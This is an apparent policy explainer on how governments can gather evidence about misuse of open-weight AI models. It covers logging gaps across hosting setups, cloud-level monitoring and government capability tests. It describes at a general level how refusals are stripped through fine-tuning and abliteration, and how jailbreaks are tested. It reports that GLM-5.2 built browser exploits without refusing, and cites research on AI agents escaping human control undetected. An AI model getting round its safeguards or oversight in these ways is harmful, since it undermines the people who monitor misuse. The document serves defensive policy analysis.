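# Sources of Evidence for Governments Monitoring the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models

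## What governments need to know about open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the capable ones now come from Chinese developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else, and a researcher with little money can study a system that was very expensive to build. Fraudsters can use these models too. Some future model may be too dangerous to publish, and governments need evidence to judge whether one is.

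The judgement affects whether governments restrict open-weight models. In 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration debated sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open-weight models, then backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Two years earlier, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had advised the government to leave the models then available unrestricted and to monitor for signs of danger. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes what that monitoring would involve.

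### Weights, safeguards and publication

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The computer converts a user's words into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next fragment of text. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through it and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights so that its predictions improve. The finished weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing.

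A closed model's files stay with the developer, and users send requests to a server that runs the model and returns only the answer. With an open-weight model, users can download the files and run the model on their own or rented machines (self-hosting), or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device. Most are not "open source" in the strict sense because their developers withhold the training data and code, but this makes little difference to misuse, for which the weights are enough.

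Developers try to prevent harmful use with two kinds of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. They also use external safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and bans on offending accounts. Publishing the model's weights removes the external safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off an external filter.

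Trained refusals take a little more work to remove. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. People fine-tune models for many harmless purposes, such as teaching them a neglected language, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also undo safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker need not collect these examples, because the model can write them on request. Another method is abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. Either method produces a derivative, a new model made from a published one, which its maker can also publish. The skill required therefore matters less than it seems to, because once one competent team has removed the safeguards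 and published the result, anyone can download it.

These risks are more serious because developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop many casual users, but it could not remove the copies people already have. Developers can also release models without a hosting platform, as the French company Mistral AI did when it released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA notes is designed to avoid control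 by any one party. A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but cannot make users install it.

A closed model can become open at any time, but this change cannot be reversed. A government that waits for proof of harm before acting will get it only after the model's files have been widely copied.

### Collect, compare, act

The NTIA, part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote its report in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, drawing on 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open-weight models at that time, or to show that restrictions would never be right. Because of this uncertainty, it proposed collecting evidence about what the models can do and the effects of those capabilities, comparing that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and acting if the thresholds are crossed.

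The *Recommendations* section of NTIA's report proposes that the government keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would track one or more quantities, called indicators, and list possible responses. They would also set a threshold for each indicator, at which the government would consider stepping in. Indicators can be technical, such as an AI system's ability to act on the world outside the computer, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy a physical material needed for a weapon.

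Good indicators are hard to choose. A model's size is a convenient indicator, but it can be misleading. The executive order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Yet the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 did better on a number of standard tests than the company's earlier Llama 2 with 70 billion. A threshold based on size would have covered only the weaker model. Setting thresholds has been no easier. Tse and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2026, there were none specific to open-weight models.

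Because published weights can't be recalled, NTIA put most weight on leading indicators, which are measurements that predict what open-weight models will be able to do. The most obvious indicator is what the best closed models can already do. If a closed model learns to break into a corporate network this spring, an open-weight model will probably manage the same after some delay. The agency called that delay the "policymaking runway", and recent estimates of it are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a general measure, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer gap for skill at cyberattacks. Restrictions work best before the delay ends, and few legislatures pass a law in six months. Defenders can also use the time to prepare, which is how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI),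 the British government's model-testing body, treats it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

An appendix to the NTIA report works through one risk as an example of how a government might decide. The risk is that AI models could let more people build some kind of weapon, and in smaller teams, making an attack inside the country more likely. NTIA uses two indicators for this risk. The first is how much expertise a person needs with a model's help, on a four-step scale from a specialised doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult. The second is where that person can get the materials, ranging from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop or an internet search.

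A grid then lists possible responses for each combination of required skill and access to materials. If building the weapon still requires a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials are just as available but the work requires a doctorate, the grid lists only controls on materials. The agency intended these entries as examples and left specialists to set the actual thresholds.

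In this example, the numbers would have to come from different sources. Experts can estimate the first indicator by testing models, and the agency suggests they start by red-teaming (playing the attacker against) the best open and closed ones. The second indicator has little to do with AI and requires knowing what chemical and biological suppliers sell, to whom, and under which rules. Neither indicator would show whether anyone is trying to build the weapon.

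### From capability to damage

A dangerous ability harms nobody until a person gets hold of it, wants to use it and succeeds. It helps to lay out the steps in between as a chain of facts, each of which a government would want to know:

1. Capability: what can the model do, once someone has removed its safeguards?
2. Possession: who has a copy?
3. Modification: what have people changed in it, and have they passed the changed version on?
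4. Harmful use: who uses it to do harm?
5. Attempts: what attacks, frauds or purchases follow?
6. Damage: what do victims lose?

The second and third links depend on each other. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of model holder: ordinary users who run the models they find, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. A model that only the last group can modify may be less safe than it looks, because one of those organisations could publish a modified version that ordinary users can run.

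Researchers who put numbers on AI risk use similar chains. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario into how often someone starts it, how probably it runs its course, and how much harm it does at the end. The paper's complaint about studies of capability alone is that they often leave out how attackers behave and the exact path by which harm comes about. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

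expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An agency that counts only attempted frauds can miss a rise in losses, as a hypothetical example shows. Two hundred fraudsters each write to ten companies a year, posing as a supplier who has changed banks. Of these 2,000 attempts, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the 40 successes cause $2 million in losses. A developer then publishes a model that writes better letters, and the success rate doubles to 4 percent. Losses rise to $4 million, but the agency would report no change because there were still 2,000 attempts.

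*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated higher risk in seven of its nine cyberattack scenarios when attackers used the best AI systems of the time, and no single factor accounted for the increase. The study warns against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which are tentative. Still, if AI can affect any of the four factors, monitoring only one is not enough.

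### Marginal risk

Whether the fraudsters' extra $2 million is a reason to restrict the model depends on what they would have done without it. If a closed model would have written equally good letters for all of them, they would have taken the same money and publication added nothing to the losses. If closed models would have refused to help half of them, publication accounts for about $1 million. This difference is the marginal risk, the risk that a published model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already allow.

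According to NTIA, a restriction is justified only if the risk from an open-weight model is greater than the risk from closed models, other technology, and open-weight models already in circulation. The last condition is needed because published weights can't be recalled, so a rule can only affect models that nobody has released yet. The agency admitted that this condition creates a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive too late.

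A second weakness of the idea is that each new model can look harmless next to the one before it while the total risk keeps growing, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent. To detect this growth, a government has to keep an old baseline as well as a current one. Often even the current baseline is missing. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools.

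Marginal risk is also hard to assess from incidents of harm. A hospital hit by ransomware knows it was attacked, but it rarely knows whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none. Without that detail, the case is little help in judging whether publishing model weights added to the risk.

### Which sources reach which links

No single source covers the whole chain. Tests of models give good evidence about the first link but almost none about the last. Records made after a model has been used cover the other end, but the people who make them see the attempt or the harm, not the model. The middle is the hardest part to monitor because no model provider can watch a self-hosted copy run. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals for the middle, including abuse of comparable closed models, derivatives on public platforms, and shared warnings about incidents, but they concede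 that these signals don't close the gap.

The table separates what each source can show from what it can only suggest.

| Source | Links it can show | Links it can only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Capability, before and after modification | Attempts that may become possible |
| AI companies' threat reports (accounts of malicious users found on their own services) | Harmful use and attempts on those services | Harmful use of similar open-weight models elsewhere |
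| Hosting platform records and internet scans | Modification, where people publish the derivative | Possession, through download counts and exposed servers |
| Criminal forums and markets | Modification and harmful use, as sellers and buyers describe them | Possession; attempts |
| Malware samples and intrusion investigations | Attempts; damage in the cases investigated | Harmful use of a particular model |
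| Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery | Damage, since the imagery is itself a harm | Modification; harmful use |
| Records of DNA suppliers and financial institutions | Attempts, as suspicious orders and payments; some financial damage | Harmful use of any AI model |
| Incident databases and mandatory incident reports | Damage and attempts that someone reported | Harmful use of a particular model |
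| Intelligence agencies and police | Possession, harmful use and attempts by the people under investigation | The same links among everyone else |

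## Why use of self-hosted models leaves few records

Most records of AI use exist because a company runs a model for other people and needs to know something about who requested what in order to bill customers, fix faults and stop abuse. Someone who runs a model only for themselves has no such reason to keep records, and nobody else can record their requests. How much investigators can learn about a case of misuse therefore depends more on whose computer ran the model than on which model was used.

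Suppose a fraudster wants a DeepSeek model to write letters in which he poses as a supplier that has changed banks. He could use DeepSeek's own service, pay an inference provider that hosts the model, install it on a machine rented from a cloud company, or install it on his own computer. These options would produce much the same letters but leave very different records.

| Who could see | Developer's own service | Inference provider | Rented cloud machine | User's own hardware |
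|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Developer | Provider, but not the developer | Normally only the user | Only the user |
| Identity | Developer | Provider | Cloud company | Nobody |
| Payment | Developer | Provider | Cloud company | The shop that sold the computer |
| Network traffic | Internet company sees visits to an AI service | Internet company sees visits to an AI service | Cloud company sees volumes of data | Internet company sees only what the user does online |
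| Computing load | Developer | Provider | Cloud company | Nobody outside the building |
| What survives | Account and payment records; prompts for as long as the developer keeps them | Account, payment and usage records; prompts for a few weeks or not at all | Bills and usage records | Files on the user's disk, until he erases them |

### Four ways to run the same model

DeepSeek has the fullest record of use when people use its own service. According to its *Privacy Policy*, the company collects account details, whatever the user types, IP addresses, device identifiers and, for paid services, payment data. A government may still struggle to obtain these records. For example, Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has a *Privacy Policy* that names a Singapore company as responsible for users' data, but the policy covers only individuals. Businesses and programmers who connect their own software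 to the models have a separate agreement. An investigator would first have to work out which company holds the data and under which contract.

Investigators may also have little time to obtain any records that do exist. OpenAI, for comparison, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. If a victim notices a false invoice two months later, logs like these may already have been deleted.

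An inference provider can technically see as much as the developer would, but it often keeps less. Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. The developers cannot get into the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Whether AWS keeps prompts depends on the model. It keeps all traffic for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps traffic for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts gpt-oss-120b and the other OpenAI models with published weights.

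Such differences exist partly because some developers, as AWS's *Data retention* notes, make human review of traffic a condition of access to their models. A developer that has published its weights can't easily demand this, because a host can download the files itself. For models that allow it, customers can also choose a setting that stops AWS from writing prompts or answers to persistent storage.

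OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many inference providers, stores the length and timing of each request but not the text, unless the user opts in. It makes exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material and for certain providers that keep text to prevent abuse. Users can avoid providers whose retention rules they dislike, but they cannot have OpenRouter delete their activity logs. A fraudster using OpenRouter would probably leave behind an account, a payment and a list of request times and lengths. These records could support a suspicion the police already had but would be unlikely to prompt a new one.

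If he rents a machine, the cloud company supplies the hardware and does not normally read what he runs on it. It does know a good deal about the hardware. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours of use, the power draw and the network traffic for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An auditor can use records like these to calculate how much computing a customer did, with a formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

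computing done = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

If eight chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second ran at 40 percent of that speed for ten days (864,000 seconds), they would do about 2.8 × 10^21 operations. A translation agency and a fraud ring could both reach that total, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

A fraudster who runs a model on his own computer needs no account and pays no bill for using it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI agents that have escaped human control. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. For agents that run entirely on local hardware, the paper puts the traces visible from outside at "close to zero". The paper is not about fraud, but its reasoning still applies because it depends on where the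 model runs, regardless of who directs it. The computer's operating system can record what its programs do, but only someone with control of the machine can read that record. When the agent goes online, its traffic blends in with ordinary browsing. A software engineer told the researchers that a local agent leaves the same traces as a person at the same computer.

The people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most trust in watching for connections to the few companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to send each step of its reasoning to the company. This method would not detect an agent that uses a model on the user's own disk, which needs no such connection. For local agents, Bollinger and colleagues list only leaked data and software flaws that an agent introduces into public code, and they warn that even this short list overstates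 what an observer would see. The only outside sign of a local agent may be a complaint from somebody who dealt with it.

It is less clear how many people can run a capable model at home. One interviewee put the minimum for a leading model at eight to sixteen specialised chips, and at 72 or more for some designs. Another called models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". If they are right, ambitious offenders will have to rent hardware, which creates billing records. But writing a fraudulent letter about a change of bank account does not require a leading model, and small models are improving. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good laptop, that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used more computation on each answer. Judgements from early 2026 about what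 home computers cannot do may already be out of date.

### Why the developer has no central view

Every request to a closed model has to pass through servers that its developer controls or has approved. Once the weights are published, users can run the model on their own hardware, and their requests no longer have to pass through those servers. The weights are a data file and cannot transmit anything themselves. Users choose the program that runs them, so if the developer supplied one that reported every request, a user could load the same weights into another.

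Modification makes tracing even harder. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of alteration and redistribution in several countries. The original developer may therefore not know who made the version a criminal uses. Tse and colleagues list developers' inability to trace misuse to its source among the risks of publication, and watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) are little help when users can strip them out. Tse and colleagues also call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped", an admission from inside the industry, since Z.ai co-wrote their framework.

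A developer that offers its open-weight model through its own service can observe some of the model's users. These users are not representative of the rest, because anyone who expects a ban has a reason to use the model elsewhere.

### The case for monitoring at the cloud level

When a user runs a model on a rented machine, the cloud company is the only outside party left that could monitor the use. Large models need many expensive chips, which relatively few companies rent out, and those companies already collect much of the relevant data. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider what a cloud company could do. It could verify who its customers are, scan a targeted part of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing.

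They think these checks work best in combination. Suppose a classifier flags possible work on a pathogen and the same account's computing load jumps. The company might then inspect a small set of raw logs, unless the customer is, for example, a verified vaccine laboratory that normally does such work. Neither signal alone would justify the intrusion.

Cloud companies can scan content much more easily when they also run the model. Scanning the content of customers who rent bare hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which seals data inside the chip so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In principle, a checking program could run inside the sealed area and report only a warning. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS in May 2026 and found that none of them offered sealed processing through their model services,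 although Google and AWS sold the underlying technology. Without an agreed checking program inside the sealed area, confidential computing would let the cloud company see less than it does now.

Patterns of computing use may not distinguish misuse from ordinary activity. Searching a large body of software for flaws can use a lot of computing and so might stand out, but Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such use is exceptional enough, or will remain so. Writing fraudulent letters would never stand out. In another area of computer security, an engineer who had spent years trying to automate the flagging of odd server behaviour told Bollinger and colleagues, "we never really succeeded at that".

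Identity checks need the least new technology. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A March 2025 copy of the rule's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). Critics have argued that such checks conflict with privacy law. They are also easy to evade if cloud companies work separately, because a customer can split its computing among several of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that cloud companies share information, which would give more companies access to customer data.

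A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects cloud customers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), designed it to stop companies from getting round chip export controls by renting chips in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, equivalent to several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule gives data centres a reason to identify their largest customers, but does not require them to find out what those customers do with a model. A fraudster renting eight chips would fall far below the threshold.

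Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of running models and found that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them. The ratings describe large commercial providers and leave out consumer hardware. None of the 20 was adequate against a provider that had the resources of a state and was determined to evade it. For ordinary crime, the more immediate problem is that strict checks on rented machines would give offenders a reason to buy their own, or to settle for a smaller model that runs on what they have.

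### The privacy interest of lawful users

Lawful users value being able to run models themselves, and the legal doubts about monitoring reflect this. A lawyer may want help with a client's file that professional rules forbid her to send to an outside company. A journalist may have documents that would identify a source. Tse and colleagues note that local models are also useful in places without a reliable internet connection, and for security teams responding to an attack, who can run a model on their own systems instead of depending on an outside provider.

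A provider's promise to delete prompts protects a lawyer or journalist less than never sending them, because stored prompts can leak, a court can order the company to hand them over, and the company can change its policy. As Ansari points out, monitoring the use of models is also more intrusive than monitoring their training, because prompts can reveal a great deal about the people who write them. A government could not require records of a fraudster's local prompts without also requiring a lawyer's, since nobody can tell in advance which user is the fraudster.

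### How missing records distort the count

Misuse that leaves few records also distorts the statistics on the misuse that people do find. In an invented example, criminals run 1,000 campaigns in a year, 600 of them on closed services and 400 on self-hosted open-weight models. Observers detect 30 percent of the campaigns on closed services and 1 percent of the self-hosted ones:

- closed services: 600 × 0.30 = 180 known campaigns
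- self-hosted models: 400 × 0.01 = 4 known campaigns

Open-weight models appear in 4 of the 184 known campaigns, or about 2 percent, but their true share is 40 percent. An official who read only the case files would conclude that criminals rarely use them.

If the official knew both detection rates, they could divide 4 by 0.01 to recover the 400. But nobody knows the rate for self-hosted models, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The same four cases would imply 800 campaigns at a rate of 0.5 percent and 200 at 2 percent. The number of cases detected also varies by chance, so even if the rate were 1 percent, observers would find two or fewer in roughly one year out of four.

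Trends in known misuse can mislead as well. Suppose the closed services improve their account bans, and 200 of the 600 campaigns move to self-hosted models. At the same detection rates, observers would now find 120 campaigns on closed services and 6 on self-hosted models. Known misuse would have fallen by almost a third, from 184 cases to 126, although criminals were still running 1,000 campaigns. The companies could truthfully report success even though a fifth of the campaigns had moved to models where the government could detect very few of them.

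Observers may well find no cases of misuse even when misuse is occurring. Suppose there are 50 campaigns using self-hosted models, each with a 1 percent chance of being detected, independently of the others. The chance that observers detect none of them is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If the detection rate on closed services is 30 percent, the chance of missing even ten campaigns there is less than 3 percent.

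Silence is still some evidence that campaigns are rare. An official who first thought "no campaigns" and "50 campaigns" equally likely, and then heard of none, should lower the probability of 50 campaigns from 50 percent to about 38 percent. There would have to be about 300 campaigns before the probability of hearing nothing fell below 5 percent. Even these figures overstate how informative silence is, because real detections tend to come in clusters. One seized server may expose a dozen campaigns at once, and for the same average rate of detection, clustering makes a year with no cases more likely.

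If the detection rate stays at 1 percent, more years without a detected campaign would add evidence only slowly. Raising the rate to 10 percent would help much more, cutting the chance of missing all 50 campaigns from 61 percent to about half a percent.

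## Government tests of published models

A government can find out what an open-weight model can do without having to catch anyone misusing it. Its testers can download the published files, run the model on machines they control, and give it tasks. Two government bodies regularly publish the results of such tests. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is Britain's AISI, which mostly tests the leading closed models but, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also tests open ones to track how abilities spread.

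### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July. By then, anyone could have been using the model for three weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the work in enough detail for a reader to follow it from start to finish.

The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's own service or an inference provider, where results might have differed, especially on safeguards. Running their own copy also kept Z.ai from seeing the test questions.

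CAISI ran the version of the model with weights rounded from 16 bits to 8, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. Rounding or a wrong setting can make a model perform worse, so the testers repeated two public tests for which Z.ai had published scores, a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics contest. They got the same results, which rules out a badly broken installation. The match gives less assurance about the hacking results, because Z.ai had published no cyber scores to compare with.

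Even when a model is installed correctly, small details change its scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without Z.ai's instruction on how to format answers. A criminal group that spends months refining its instructions for break-ins may get more out of the model than government testers did in three weeks.

In the cyber and software tests, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent that could run commands, read the results and try again until it had used up a fixed budget. The hardest cyber test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for up to 16 milestones, from making the program crash to running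 code of the attacker's choice. A score of 20 percent therefore means that a model reached a fifth of the milestones, not that it took over the browser in a fifth of its attempts.

A second cyber test, CTF-Archive, consists of "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a program in another programming language. In SWE-Bench Verified, it must fix real bugs in well-known public software. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, next to those of another open-weight model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three closed American models.

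| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
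| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All five models score so close to full marks in mathematics that the test can no longer separate them. GLM-5.2 fell furthest behind the closed models in cyber and on PortBench, so an official who looked only at science and mathematics would think it nearly level with them. Differences of two or three points mean little. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared GLM-5.2 with a newer open-weight model that July and reported an ExploitBench score of 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

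CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards switched off to measure their maximum ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on. The scores are a fair comparison of ability, but an official estimating marginal risk would also need to know how much of the closed models' ability an ordinary customer can use.

### Refusals

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's own refusals in two ways, with opposite results. In the first test, CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round refusals. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

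The second test used ten ExploitBench tasks. The testers counted how many messages a model would exchange, up to 300, before it refused to continue or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused, although it was building working attacks on a browser. Nobody had told it that the purpose was criminal, and a defender might ask for the same work to check a fix. An attacker could therefore get this help by not mentioning a criminal purpose.

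CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only what they can get by prompting. It did not test any version with the refusals removed. A poor result on refusals shows that misusing the model takes no technical skill. For an open-weight model, this is more informative than a good result, which holds only until somebody publishes a copy with its refusals removed.

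Refusals vary a good deal between open-weight models. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks of this kind. This resistance protects the people who use the model, such as a company whose agent reads incoming email, but it does not stop a user who means harm.

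### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI uses item response theory to estimate how far an open-weight model is behind the best closed ones. Percentage scores do not show this directly, because ten points on an easy test and ten points on a hard one are different amounts of ability, and not every model has taken every test. Examiners developed item response theory to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats the models as the students and the test tasks as the exam questions.

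Each model gets one number for its ability and each task gets one for its difficulty. In the units of CAISI's charts, the two numbers give the chance that the model solves the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best reproduces all the test results. CAISI fitted 15 benchmarks and 35 models this way for its general chart in the GLM-5.2 report.

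Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a success rate of about 91 percent. The same 400 points raise the success rate much less on a task that is far out of reach. If the weaker model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 9 percent of the time.

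The method can also estimate a model's score when it hasn't attempted every task, which is how CAISI arrived at 32 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Its weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model's ability. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored higher than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5 percent to 42.2), but lower on another, Cybench (40.0 to 49.5). A single cyber score would average these results and hide that each model did better on one of the benchmarks.

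### From points to months

Testers convert an open-weight model's score into a lag by finding the first closed model to reach the same level and counting the months between the two releases. They can also draw separate trend lines through the open-weight and closed models that set new records, then measure how far apart the lines are in time.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model scored 800 points, with a margin of error of 28. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, had scored about the same, so CAISI reported a lag of eight months. The best closed model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

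The choice of tests adds far more uncertainty than the margin of error. If the American record rose from roughly 800 to 1,260 in eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month on average, so the 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about two months behind instead of eight, because it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

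Outsiders will find this hard to settle because some of CAISI's tests are not public. Two of the nine benchmarks it used for V4 Pro, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, were kept private, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Outsiders cannot rerun these tests or check them for unfair questions. A sceptical reader could also suspect CAISI of choosing tests on which American models do well. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to assess "adversary AI", and in NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates".

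Keeping some tests private is useful, though, because developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text collected from the web, and the score then partly measures memory. GLM-5.2's results are consistent with this. It was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points behind on the private PortBench. The contrast remains after converting the scores to odds, which roughly allows for the difference in difficulty. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. These results don't prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions, because PortBench may demand longer stretches of careful work, at which GLM-5.2 may be weaker.

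CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, which prevents it from dropping tests because of how the model scored. Critics can still object to the original selection, and tests by other evaluators do more to address that objection.

### AISI's simulated attacks

In July 2026, AISI published its own estimate of the lag, covering only cyber skills. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

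The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are within reach of someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need up to ten years, and 8 need more than that. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison is least certain at the hardest level, where the danger is greatest, because that level has only eight tasks and one task more or less changes the success rate by 12.5 points.

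The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to reach the end, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models when it was released.

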